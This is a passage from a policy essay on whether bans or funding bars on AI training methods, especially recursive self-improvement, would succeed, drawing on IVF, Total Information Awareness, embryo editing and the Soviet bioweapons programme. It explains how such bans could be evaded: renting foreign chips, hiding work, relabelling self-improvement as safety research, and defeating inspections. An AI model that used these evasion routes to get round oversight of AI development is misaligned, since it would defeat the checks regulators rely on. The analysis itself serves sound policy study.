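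Vague wording would make all of this worse. Suppose a rider provided that no federal money "may be used to advance recursive self-improvement". An official deciding on a grant for weak-to-strong training, in which a less capable model teaches a more capable one, could read the rider carefully and approve the grant, or could remember what happened to the CDC's budget and choose a politically safer project. Nobody would record the second decision as an effect of the law. A list of permitted methods, like Bush's list of permitted cell lines, would prevent many such refusals, but it would go out of date much faster than a list of cell lines.

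Even a temporary loss of funding could be damaging, because AI changes faster than stem cell biology. American stem cell researchers needed about three years to begin catching up, and their field was still recognizable when they returned to it. Three years before the bills of late 2026, most commercial chatbots still answered one message at a time. A university group that spent that long looking for a new sponsor might find that its methods applied to models nobody used any more.

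## Whether the work moves to private developers

When a research group loses its public grant, a company may pay for the same work. Critics of funding bars often raise this as an objection. They expect developers to build the technology anyway, with investors' money and less attention to safety.

According to this displacement claim, private money keeps the technology going but replaces a smaller share of the safety research. Suppose public grants pay for 40 projects that advance a technology and 10 that study its dangers. The government withdraws the grants, and companies take up 30 of the first kind and 3 of the second. Research on the technology has fallen by a quarter and research on its dangers by 70 percent, so both parts of the claim are true, even though withdrawing the grants slowed the technology. If companies had taken up 8 of the 10 safety projects, only the first part would be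 true.

### Fertility treatment without federal money

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means fertilising an egg outside the body and placing the resulting embryo in the uterus. Federal money was unavailable for IVF research long before the Dickey–Wicker Amendment of 1996. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) stopped making new grants for it in August 1975. The HEW Ethics Advisory Board later wrote that the department's rules forbade support until the board had acted.

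The department did not convene the board until September 1978, two months after Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in England. By then American experimentation had "virtually ceased" for lack of money, according to Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research*. So the bar at first caused a stall that private money did not prevent.

In 1979 the board unanimously advised the government to lift the bar. According to the National Academies' *Barriers to Progress in In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer*, the board supported government funding for research on embryos up to 14 days after fertilisation, provided the research aimed to make IVF safer and more effective.

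*The New Abortion* (Fox and Ziegler, 2025) uses archives to explain why the government ignored this advice. An anti-abortion group organised a campaign against the funding and claimed to have gathered more than 12,000 letters. In a confidential memo, staff told the new health secretary, Patricia Harris, that acting on the report could lead to rules protecting women and their children, but that public protest was inevitable. Harris did nothing, and the board's charter lapsed in 1980. Boonstra notes in *Human Embryo and Fetal Research* that the board had not approved a single application. The rule requiring the board's approval stayed in force, so nobody could get a grant.

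Private clinics then built the industry. The first American IVF baby was born in December 1981, after treatment at a clinic in Virginia. The National Academies counted 169 centres in 1988, and the Congressional Research Service's *Assisted Reproductive Technology Regulation and Oversight*, updated in November 2026, puts the number at roughly 500 in 2021. Clinics that reported their results that year accounted for more than 97,000 babies, about 2.7 percent of American births. The first part of the displacement claim is plainly true of IVF, though substantial private money came only after Louise Brown's birth had shown that IVF could work.

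Research also continued, funded by patients' fees, drug companies and university budgets. Another Congressional Research Service report, *Human Embryo Research*, found that most privately funded work took place at IVF clinics and that much of it aimed to make IVF more efficient. After President Clinton declined to fund most embryo research in 1994, scientists complained that infertile couples were paying for research the government should have funded, according to The Scientist's *President's Action on Embryos Drawing Fire From Scientists*.

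### What the clinics left unstudied

After a decade of private growth, the National Academies found that the treatment still seldom worked. Only 8.9 percent of egg retrievals ended in a live birth. The share of treatment cycles that led to a pregnancy rose from 14.1 percent in 1985 to 16.9 percent in 1986, but probably because clinics had more practice and chose younger, more promising patients, not because their methods had improved much. Doctors still did not know how to recognise a viable embryo, how freezing affected embryos, or how many to transfer at once.

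These gaps affected safety as well as success. A doctor who can't tell which embryo will develop has a reason to transfer several, and carrying twins or triplets is more dangerous for the mother and children. The National Academies cited an estimate that a working ethics board would have received more than 100 grant applications, so scientists were apparently willing to do more research than private funders would support.

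The President's Council on Bioethics' *Reproduction and Responsibility* (2004) looked more directly at safety. A quarter of a century after Louise Brown's birth, nobody had carried out a controlled study that followed the long-term health of children conceived this way. Clinics had no duty to publish harmful effects. The council's best example is a technique in which a technician injects a single sperm into an egg. Researchers discovered it by accident in 1992, clinics were using it two years later, and by 2001 it featured in 49 percent of IVF cycles. (Much of the long-term evidence has since come from the Nordic countries, where public health registers let researchers follow children for decades.)

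A 1992 law requires clinics to report their success rates, but Congress passed it in response to exaggerated advertising, and Fox and Ziegler note that it has no clear means of enforcement. In 2021, 48 clinics either did not submit their data or did not approve its publication. The CDC, which runs the reporting system, paused this work after dismissing the researchers responsible for it in April 2025. In its 2026 spending law, Congress told the agency to restore the programme and to start publishing data on medical complications among patients and egg donors. By late November, the agency had not begun publishing the complications data.

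This is good evidence that safety research on IVF fell short of what doctors and patients needed. It is weaker evidence that safety research lagged behind other IVF research, because nobody seems to have counted the two separately. The basic biology was missing too, which held back the treatment itself.

### How much the funding bar explains

Federal money might have improved oversight because it comes with conditions. In 1994, an NIH expert panel recommended funding embryo research partly for this reason. Its co-chair for policy, Patricia King, said federal funding would bring "consistent ethical and scientific review at the national level" to work that private laboratories were doing without it, as BioWorld reported. Legal scholars Calandrillo and Deliganis likewise argue that the government's reluctance to fund this research limited the health department's power to oversee it, according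 to The Regulatory Review's *The Wild West of Fertility Clinics* (2021).

The President's Council found that the government "robustly" regulated gene transfer research, which federal money supported, and that an NIH committee had long discussed new experiments in public. The comparison with fertility clinics is imperfect, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also had firm legal authority over gene transfer, but not over much of what fertility clinics do.

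Other explanations for the weak oversight of IVF are at least as persuasive. Fox and Ziegler argue that a lack of regulation suited both sides of the abortion debate. Opponents of abortion disliked the destruction of embryos but did not want to campaign against a treatment that produces babies. Supporters of abortion rights were telling voters to keep government out of reproduction, and calling for IVF rules would have undercut that message. American law also treats IVF mainly as medical practice, which the states regulate through doctors' licences and malpractice suits. Defenders of the clinics add, in an article that Senator Duckworth's office (2024) reprinted, that countries with stricter rules tend to have more centralised health systems.

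European experience also counts against blaming the funding bar alone. *Balancing animal welfare and assisted reproduction* describes a 2007 statement in which a task force of the European fertility society complained that clinics often adopted new techniques without properly evaluating their safety. Britain is the strongest counterexample, because it shows that a government can withhold money from a technology and still regulate it. Its Medical Research Council refused in 1971 to fund the scientists whose work led to Louise Brown's birth, and they relied largely on private money. Britain still created a national regulator for fertility treatment in 1990.

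Fertility doctors instead reply that the private system worked. Gleicher (2018) argues in *Expected advances in human fertility treatments and their likely translational consequences* that IVF developed successfully without government help and that its practitioners took ethical concerns seriously. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) calls IVF one of the most heavily regulated procedures in American medicine. Gleicher has a point about the outcome, since millions of IVF children are alive and most appear healthy. But doctors learned this by treating people. If an early technique had caused harm that appeared only at age 20, the data clinics were collecting would not have revealed it.

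IVF clinics had strong reason to study whether a patient would have a baby, because patients choose clinics on that basis, but much less reason to study what happened to the child two decades later. AI companies similarly have more reason to study faults that customers notice than harms that take years to appear. Market pressure for safety is probably weaker in AI, though, because a dangerous model could harm people who have never used it, while IVF's risks fall mostly on the clinic's own patients and their children.

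### Total Information Awareness

A programme that never moved to private developers gives clearer support to the second part of the displacement claim. In 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started Total Information Awareness (TIA). Its director, the retired admiral John Poindexter, wanted software that could find signs of a planned attack in huge collections of records, such as visa applications, car rentals and airline tickets. The programme also funded research on protecting the privacy of everyone else in those records.

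After a public outcry, Congress cut off funding for TIA in the defence spending law for 2004. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) reprints the clause, which forbids spending on TIA or any successor. The clause exempts "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" described in a classified annex and intended for foreign intelligence on terrorism. Agencies could use these tools only abroad or against people who were not US citizens.

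Congress had therefore moved part of the research instead of ending it. Sniffen (2004), in *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies*, cited people with direct knowledge of the contracts who said that some of 18 projects on extracting evidence and finding links between people had survived. Congress also left alone a similar $64 million programme at the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), an office that served the intelligence agencies. At least six of the companies and university researchers with ARDA contracts had also worked for Poindexter. But some contractors lost money. The head of one Texas software company described a seven-figure budget shortfall.

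Two years later, National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006) identified two of the projects that had moved to ARDA. One was the prototype that tied TIA's tools together, for which the Pentagon had awarded a $19 million contract in 2002. It became "Basketball" and had funding until at least September 2004. The other, Genoa II, was meant to help analysts anticipate attacks. It became "Topsail" and won a $3.7 million contract as late as October 2005, but by early 2006 an Air Force spokesman said it was being cancelled for lack of funds.

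The privacy research did worse. Its most ambitious project was a "privacy appliance", a device between an analyst and a private database that would block searches that could identify ordinary citizens, show sensitive details only to authorised users and keep a record that nobody could alter. Work on it at PARC, a research centre in California, ended when Congress cut off the funding. The National Research Council concluded that research on data mining continued at various agencies, while research on "privacy-management technology" did not.

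That conclusion is uncertain because the council used only unclassified sources, so it could not rule out secret work on privacy, and it relied on National Journal for much of its account of the transfer. National Journal was more tentative, reporting that the prototype's privacy tools "may have been discontinued or scaled back". The appliance also might not have worked, since, as the council pointed out, protecting several databases separately does not guarantee privacy once someone merges them. Still, the end of the work at PARC and the survival of several of the data-mining projects are well documented.

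TIA cannot show that private developers take over when public money stops, because the new sponsor was another public body, which Congress had agreed to fund. It does show that the protective part of a programme can disappear while the part that alarmed people survives. The two parts had separate contracts, and an intelligence office had much more use for software that finds suspects than for a device that restricts its own analysts.

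A funding bar in AI could easily have the same result. Suppose Congress barred federal money for training models with a certain method but exempted national security. Defence and intelligence agencies could keep paying contractors to use the method, while a university using a science grant to study the method's dangers would have to stop. An exemption for safety research would do more to prevent this than a broader ban on the whole programme.

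### Start-ups that edit embryos

Embryo editing changes the DNA of an embryo, and any child born from it passes the changes on to later generations. Two federal spending riders restrict it in the United States. Dickey–Wicker bars federal funding for the research. Since December 2015, a second rider has also forbidden the FDA to review proposals to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and a clinical trial cannot lawfully begin without that review. In most states, a company can still edit embryos in a laboratory with its own money as long as nobody tries to start a pregnancy with them, though press reports often describe the technique as banned in the United States.

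Investors have funded work in this gap between the two restrictions. The company Preventive had raised about $30 million by November 2025 from backers including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to Business Standard (2025). Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) reported that another company, Bootstrap Bio, was seeking money. Its chief executive, Chase Denecke, told Michigan Public (2025) that the company would "basically speed up the development of this technology".

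Bootstrap Bio closed before the end of 2025, as did a third company, Manhattan Genomics, which had recently announced a team of scientific advisers. A news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society attributes the two closures to money problems and internal conflict. *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, May 2026) described Preventive and a fourth company, Origin Genomics, as still at work. Private money did arrive, but two of the four companies were short-lived.

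Strictly speaking, these companies are not an example of displacement, because the federal government never funded the editing of embryos for reproduction. They may have started because the tools improved and rich investors became interested, which could have happened under any funding rule.

The companies are a partial counterexample to the critics on safety. Preventive says its purpose is to find out whether the technique is safe, and that it will not begin human trials until it has established that it is. This commitment is believable because parents are unlikely to pay for an edit that might injure their child. Private investors will fund some safety research when safety is most of what customers are buying.

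The companies lack an outside judge of their evidence. Normally a company has to convince the FDA that its evidence justifies a trial, and the agency's scientists can ask for more. The rider prevents them from reviewing the evidence at all, so nobody at the agency would be allowed to tell Preventive whether its safety data were excellent or poor. The company has also looked at working in the United Arab Emirates, where a different authority would decide. Lawmakers could make the same mistake in AI if they barred a federal testing body from examining any model made with a restricted method, to avoid seeming to approve of it. Developers could still build such models, but the government would know less about them.

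### AI training is already private

Companies moved into IVF after the government had declined to fund it, but in AI they are already established. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 found that industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 percent in 2023. Companies also owned about 80 percent of the computing power in a dataset of AI supercomputers that the research group Epoch AI published in 2025, up from about 40 percent in 2019. Governments and universities owned most of the rest. The dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, so the exact split is uncertain, but the shift toward companies is fairly clear.

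A bar on public funding, which applies mainly to universities and public institutes, would therefore have almost no effect on frontier training, but it could still hurt safety research. Suppose, with invented figures, that public money pays for 2 percent of all work with a certain training method but 20 percent of the safety research that uses it. If the government withdraws the money and nobody replaces it, total work with the method falls by 2 percent, while safety research that uses it falls by 20 percent. Safety research then makes up a smaller share of the work with that method, even though no work has moved to private developers.

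When a law prohibits work outright, that work cannot move to a private developer in the same country unless the firm is below the law's size threshold. The claim that work "moves to the private sector" is an argument against funding bars in particular, and people overextend it when they use it against every kind of ban.

Universities matter more to safety research than their share of computing power suggests, because much of the work, like Chen and colleagues' experiments, needs little hardware. Company and university researchers often write papers together, so it is hard to say how the published research divides between them, though what each side studies is clearer. In 2025 Strauss and colleagues compared 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six American universities. The companies' research had increasingly concentrated on aligning models and testing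 them before release, with less attention to problems that appear once people are using a model, such as bias.

Publication counts also leave out work that companies don't publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some generative AI papers by six months when it considered them strategically important. In a yearly index of AI companies' openness led by Stanford researchers, the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the set of companies and some of the questions changed. Outside evaluators with privileged access also face limits, as METR did at Anthropic.

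Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A paper that explains exactly how a safeguard works can help people who want to defeat it, and a company may not want to give a competitor a method that makes models more capable as well as safer. Whatever the reason for the secrecy, if a company hires a university team that has lost its grant, the team may gain much better models and far more computing power, but other researchers may never see what it finds.

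### Why companies do safety research, and where the reasons stop

One reply to the second part of the claim is that AI companies already do a great deal of safety research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives three commercial reasons for this. Safety research protects a company's reputation with customers and recruits, helps it comply with regulation, and can make its products more useful. The paper's best example is reinforcement learning based on human preferences, which researchers first developed for safety and which turned out to make chatbots much more helpful.

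Delaney and colleagues also sorted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The mix of topics in that period was what one would expect from commercial motives. Thirty-one papers were about improving human feedback, 19 were about interpretability, and only one was about deliberately flawed model organisms. None was about controlling a model that its developer does not trust, or about the dangers that arise when several AI systems interact.

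Enough time has passed to check that map's forecasts. Delaney and colleagues expected little increase in companies' incentives to study model organisms, interactions between AI systems, or models that are safe by design. They did not include the control of untrusted models in this group, and Anthropic now monitors its own agents on a large scale. A company that relies on AI agents for its daily work has good reason to stop them from doing damage. The forecast about model organisms looks too pessimistic, at least for Anthropic, where Marks and colleagues ran their auditing experiment. Some of Anthropic's staff care about these questions for their own sake, a motive that Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out of their analysis.

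Companies have little commercial reason to fund research that mostly benefits others. If agents from three companies interact badly and crash a market, each company bears only part of the blame, and if one paid to study the problem, the other two would benefit without paying. As with independent testing, the commercial case is even weaker for research that might show that a method is too dangerous to use at all. Some companies might fund such work anyway, but a government that withdrew its own money would be relying on them to act against their financial interest.

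Rules can also weaken the commercial reasons for doing safety work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general AI system and a second firm that adapts it for customers. Both pay for their own safety work, and both earn more if the final product is safer. Suppose that without regulation the developer brings the product to a safety level of 4 and the second firm adds 6, for a total of 10. The government then requires only the second firm to reach at least 9. If the developer now does no safety work, the second firm still has to reach 9 alone. The developer loses the revenue from one unit of safety but saves the whole cost of its own work. In the model's simplest version, the saving is larger than the lost revenue, so the developer stops its safety work and the final product's safety level falls from 10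 to 9.

In that version, where the revenue split is fixed, any minimum between 8 and 10 has this effect. A higher minimum, or one that also binds the developer, can avoid it. A legislature might therefore reduce safety research at both universities and large developers if it bars public money for a training method, leaves private training alone and tries to protect the public by regulating the businesses that use the AI models. However, the model has only one developer, so customers cannot switch to a safer competitor.

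## Whether the work moves abroad or out of sight

A company barred from using a training method at home could use it in another country or keep using it at home secretly. These two possibilities call for different evidence and different remedies, though critics of bans often treat them as one objection. Work that moves abroad is usually legal where it happens, so researchers can publish it, and the government that passed the ban has to persuade other governments or extend its law to its own citizens overseas. Hidden work at home is illegal, and the remedy is inspection.

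If a foreign developer, such as a Chinese laboratory, already used the method and continues after the United States bans it, the ban may achieve little, but it has not moved that work abroad.

### Mitochondrial replacement in Mexico and Britain

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, have a few genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause fatal disease. In mitochondrial replacement, doctors move the main genetic material from an affected woman's egg into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria and has had its nucleus removed. Since 2001, the FDA has required American doctors to get its permission to use such techniques. The budget rider of December 2015 stops the agency from considering this procedure as well as edited embryos.

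John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, treated a Jordanian woman who had lost two children to a mitochondrial disease. Her son was born in April 2016, so the pregnancy must have begun in the summer of 2015, before the rider existed. Zhang was therefore avoiding the older requirement for permission, although news coverage in autumn 2016 made the case a standard example of a ban driving medicine abroad. Only part of the procedure moved abroad. According to a letter the FDA sent Zhang in 2017, his team made the embryo in the United States and exported it to Mexico, where doctors placed it in the woman's uterus.

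Zhang's team reported in 2017 that 2 to 9 percent of the boy's mitochondrial DNA carried the fault, depending on the tissue. That is probably too little to make him ill. His parents declined further testing unless it became medically necessary. One healthy baby shows that the procedure can work, but estimating how often it fails would take more cases.

A few of the mother's mitochondria always travel with the transferred material. A careful transfer carries over less than 2 percent on average, according to *Current state of the art in the transmission of mitochondrial DNA pathogenic variants*, but this share sometimes grows, and nobody knows why. In about a fifth of the embryonic stem cell lines derived from such embryos, the mother's mitochondria eventually completely replaced the donor's.

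Britain has allowed mitochondrial donation since 2015 and Australia since 2022, according to *Emerging therapeutic strategies for mitochondrial DNA-related diseases*. In Britain, the clinic and the practitioner who moves the genetic material each need a licence, and a committee of the national fertility regulator must approve each patient. *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* (Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the licensed clinic in Newcastle. Of the 22 patients who reached fertilisation, eight became pregnant. Eight babies had been born, and one pregnancy was continuing. The babies' levels of faulty mitochondrial DNA ranged from undetectable to 16 percent.

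The Newcastle team also reported that three of the 22 patients had no fertilised eggs to work with and that 33 of 160 attempts to swap the genetic material failed. For comparison, the team followed 39 women whose doctors had instead tested ordinary embryos and chosen the least affected. An embryo transfer led to a confirmed pregnancy 20 percent of the time after mitochondrial replacement and 39 percent after testing. The two groups differed medically, so the procedure may not explain the whole gap. Still, a doctor advising a patient would want to know about the gap, and nobody could have learned of it from Zhang's one case.

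The British route was slow, however, and not especially open. The full results came ten years after the law changed, and the public learned of the first births only in 2023, after a newspaper made a freedom of information request.

Research abroad can also produce good safety data without a system like Britain's. The most worrying result so far came from a registered trial in Greece that used the technique to treat infertility. Hyslop and colleagues note that in one of the trial's six babies, 40 to 60 percent of the mitochondrial DNA came from the mother. The mothers in that trial did not carry a mitochondrial disease, but the same result in an affected family could be disastrous. The Greek researchers followed a protocol and published an unwelcome result, so where the work happens seems to matter less than whether researchers there have to record failures.

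### Foreign laboratories and rented chips

An American AI developer could do what Zhang did, keeping the staff and design work at home and moving only the forbidden step abroad. This would be far easier than shipping an embryo, because an engineer in San Francisco can operate chips on another continent and receive the finished model as a file. If a statute banned training "in the United States", a developer could get round it by renting a foreign data centre. A statute that bound American companies and residents wherever their chips were would close most of that gap, though a foreign subsidiary with foreign staff would be harder to reach. A ban in one state would be weaker still, because the developer could use a data centre in another state.

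*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that covers prohibited research spread across several countries. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone. Their example is a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments would have to stop its own part, because the treaty would bar countries from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

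Without such an agreement, how far a developer could avoid a ban depends on the size of the work. Frontier training needs tens of thousands of chips, which few countries could provide at short notice, and moving it would give a foreign government power over the company's most valuable asset. Small experiments could be run anywhere. Much safety research is small, so in principle it could move most easily, but the people who do it have the least reason to move it. A doctoral student could rent a foreign chip within minutes, but the resulting thesis would describe illegal work.

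Foreign competition is a bigger problem for a national ban than relocation. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, they think the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up. Neither estimate depends on American researchers moving abroad, though both are rough figures from 2025 and come from researchers who favour a global agreement.

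### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The best-known case of banned research continuing in secret began with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The treaty forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It is a purpose ban, so a country may lawfully grow the same germs to make a vaccine. The treaty gave nobody the right to inspect. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

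The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the new work took place at Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines and did produce some. Including the military laboratories, the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records.

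Western governments suspected for years that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme, but they could not prove it. Their best evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited several sites in January 1991 and found equipment that was hard to explain, but their hosts had cleaned up and kept them out of some areas. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, twenty years after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature.

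The length of the deception suggests that a large secret may not leak by itself. It also shows that visits achieve little when the hosts decide what the visitors may see. Secrecy made the work more dangerous, because doctors in Sverdlovsk had to find out for themselves what was killing their patients. But the Soviet programme was older than the treaty and had always been secret, so the treaty did not drive it underground. Some Soviet officials believed that the Americans were cheating, although the United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969, and inspections might have reassured them.

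A company is much less able to keep such a secret than the Soviet state was, because the state controlled the police, the press and the borders. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports that a researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic that September with a public warning that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A Biopreparat scientist who tried that would have gone to prison. A company also has to sell its products, and a sudden unexplained improvement in them would attract attention.

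Still, companies can hide violations for years. Volkswagen put software that cheated emissions tests into about 11 million diesel cars, and the deception lasted until outside researchers measured the exhaust on the road. Few employees had to know about it, and forbidden AI research might need even fewer people and no factory. A government that wanted the results could also protect the company from inspectors, which would make the Soviet case a close comparison.

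### What inspectors could see

Large-scale training is easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory, which can look like any other biology building. Scher and colleagues measure data centres in H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used in 2025. They think a site with more than 100,000 is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

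These limits on computing would not stay useful for long if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four, so developers could move from sites that a satellite can find to a room in an office building. This is their main reason for restricting research as well as computing.

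Finding the chips also does not show which method a developer is using on them. The table lists what outsiders might notice about four activities and what an inspector might still be unable to tell on site.

| Activity | What outsiders might notice | What stays unclear on site |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons research in a biology laboratory | Very little, unless germs escape | Whether the germs are for weapons or vaccines |
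| Training on 100,000 chips | The building and its power supply | Which training method the code uses |
| Training on fewer than 100 chips | Very little | Whether the run is one of many |
| AI agents doing AI research | An ordinary data centre at work | Whether the agents are improving AI or serving customers |

A ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) concerns the last row, which is the hardest. Training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does, so inspectors could fit slow cables that limit a data centre to running finished models. Slow cables would hamper large training experiments, but agents that write code and plan experiments are themselves finished models, so they could keep planning better experiments.

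Scher and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They wrote in 2025 that existing models did not seem clearly able to advance AI much by doing research, and that once models could, governments would need more invasive controls on how people use them. If METR is right about how much AI has sped up Anthropic's work, then by the draft's own reasoning governments now need tighter monitoring than it describes.

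Inspectors need to read the code to verify a ban on a method. For medium-sized training runs, the draft would require the developer to show its training code and data to an international technical body before the run started. Inspectors from the United States and China would be present at the site to check that the code used only techniques from an approved list, and both countries' inspectors would have to approve the run in writing. This would fully address the second row of the table, but it would let a rival power's officials see a company's most valuable secrets.

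### Changing the label

Biopreparat made real medicines, which gave its other work a cover story. An AI developer would have several cover stories available. It could describe agents that search for better training methods as debugging, product testing or safety research. The draft treaty's definition of training methods also leaves out anything that does not alter a model's weights, such as better prompts, so a company might get some of the same gains by improving the instructions and tools around a frozen model. Because the draft encourages research on particular applications, a team could improve a general model's reasoning and report the project as drug discovery.

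Inspectors could catch a company that falsified its records by rerunning a random sample of its declared jobs and checking whether the results match. If 5 percent of the declarations were false and inspectors reran 50 jobs, the chance that all 50 declarations would be true is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent, so inspectors would find at least one false declaration about 92 percent of the time. Reruns can detect only false records, so a developer that truthfully declares its code and calls the project "safety" would pass.

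A false label is harder to maintain across a whole company. Researchers' messages, the measures used to set their bonuses and the models that eventually use their work would all have to match it, and an auditor who spent months on site could compare them. The draft provides for such auditors at high-risk organisations, and for interviews with people who used to do restricted research. It would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which seems sensible given that a defector exposed Biopreparat.

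### How the draft treaty would work

Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would form an executive council and recruit other countries. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the size at which SB 27's limits begin and less than the roughly 3 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need the approval described above, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Governments would move every cluster of more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into a facility open to inspectors.

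The research rules would apply at any scale. They would cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of training across scattered sites and improvements to AI chips, if these would bring superintelligence closer or make compliance with the treaty harder to verify. A division of the technical body would sort such research into "controlled" work, which it would monitor, and "prohibited" work, which governments would have to stop.

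Scher and colleagues think secret work would be easier to detect because few people can do this research. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the main conferences draw about 70,000 people. Interviewing groups of that size is manageable, though the Soviet programme hid a workforce of similar size. They concede that small projects, with a few researchers and ordinary computers, could escape notice.

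The draft also shares a weakness with the 1972 convention. A country that suspected cheating could request a challenge inspection, and if the executive council agreed by consensus, the accused government would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the council's founding members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. The two countries could still watch each other with satellites and spies, and a refusal would look suspicious. But a Soviet veto would have looked suspicious too, and the Soviet weapons programme survived.

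The treaty's articles contain no general exemption for safety research. The technical body could permit particular activities, and the draft lists "safety evaluations" alongside self-driving cars and medical technology, but either founding member could veto the permission. Much safety work would not need permission. Researchers could still study the insides of existing models, and training a small model organism would stay well below 10^22 operations, the amount 16 H100s perform in about a week. The research rules are a bigger obstacle because they might prohibit a safety discovery that also made models more useful, as reinforcement learning from human preferences did.

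Automated safety research would suffer most. Scher and colleagues would accept its loss. They call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble", because early systems may be either too weak to solve the problem or too dangerous to trust with it. But one of their suggested conditions for lifting the treaty is a strong field of alignment research with years of success. Human researchers would have to build that record using permitted models, which Scher and colleagues expect could take decades.

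### The calls of September 2026

No government has proposed anything so strict, but international verification gained supporters quickly in 2026. In July, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. The statement warned about AI that designs its own successors. Fortune (2026) reported that it asked Washington to support international tools for slowing development but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

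On 14 September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wrote in an open letter that the United States and China should align their rules to prevent a "race to the bottom". A week later 22 leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring governments together when AI crosses a capability threshold. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada and Australia, but nobody from the United States or China. The text does not mention RSI.

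Campaigners proposed measures that the leaders had left out. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued with two other groups on 24 September, urged governments to limit RSI "until it can be done safely" and to replace the companies' own limits with a common threshold that outsiders verify. Four days later, Brakel called for investment in verification hardware so that a later agreement could include both the United States and China. Investing in the hardware first makes sense because neither country is likely to sign a ban that it cannot check.

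The follow-up has been vaguer. Governments met in Barbados on 23 November. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that, according to the Finnish ministry, the main message was that AI should be human-centred and properly governed, with its benefits shared more evenly. A developer could agree with that message without stopping its self-improvement loop.

### What a leaky ban can still do

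Supporters of national bans reply that restricted work seldom all moves abroad. After 2001 a few American stem cell scientists left, including Roger Pedersen, who moved from California to Cambridge, England, but most stayed where their homes and colleagues were. An AI company's staff would be just as reluctant to move, and the company would also need chips, electricity and a government willing to host it. If it worked in secret, it could not recruit openly or get outside advice.

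Suppose an American company is 24 months from a dangerous level of automation when a ban takes effect. It spends six months setting up abroad and then works at 60 percent of its old pace, because it has fewer chips and some of its best people refused to go. It reaches the dangerous level after 46 months, so the ban has delayed the company by 22 months even though it failed to stop it.

The world may gain much less time than that. If a foreign rival started six months behind and kept up its pace, it would reach the same level after 30 months, so the ban would have delayed the danger by only six months. The cost of moving therefore matters most when no rival is close, or when the rival's government also has a ban.

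The rival might slow down, though. Followers learn from the leader's published research and train on its models' outputs, and they would lose both if the leader stopped. Six months would then be too low an estimate, but it would be too high if the leader's staff took jobs with the rival. A ban on the method would not prevent that unless it also covered Americans working abroad.

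## Whether a ban steers researchers towards safer methods

A company that obeys a ban at home still has its researchers and chips, and it will find another use for them. Supporters of method bans hope it will turn to a safer way of building AI. That hope depends on four premises. First, a permitted alternative exists, or researchers can find one. Second, the ban makes that alternative more attractive to the company than its other options. Third, the alternative is safer. Fourth, safety research on the old method carries over to the new one. If it doesn't, safety researchers would have to start again on systems that may be in wide use before anyone understands them.

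A ban makes the forbidden method less attractive without improving the alternative. Suppose a researcher values a project with the forbidden method at 10 points, a project with the permitted one at 4 and a job in another field at 6. After the ban, the researcher leaves the field. If a grant adds 3 points to the permitted project, the researcher stays and switches to the permitted method.

### Reprogrammed cells

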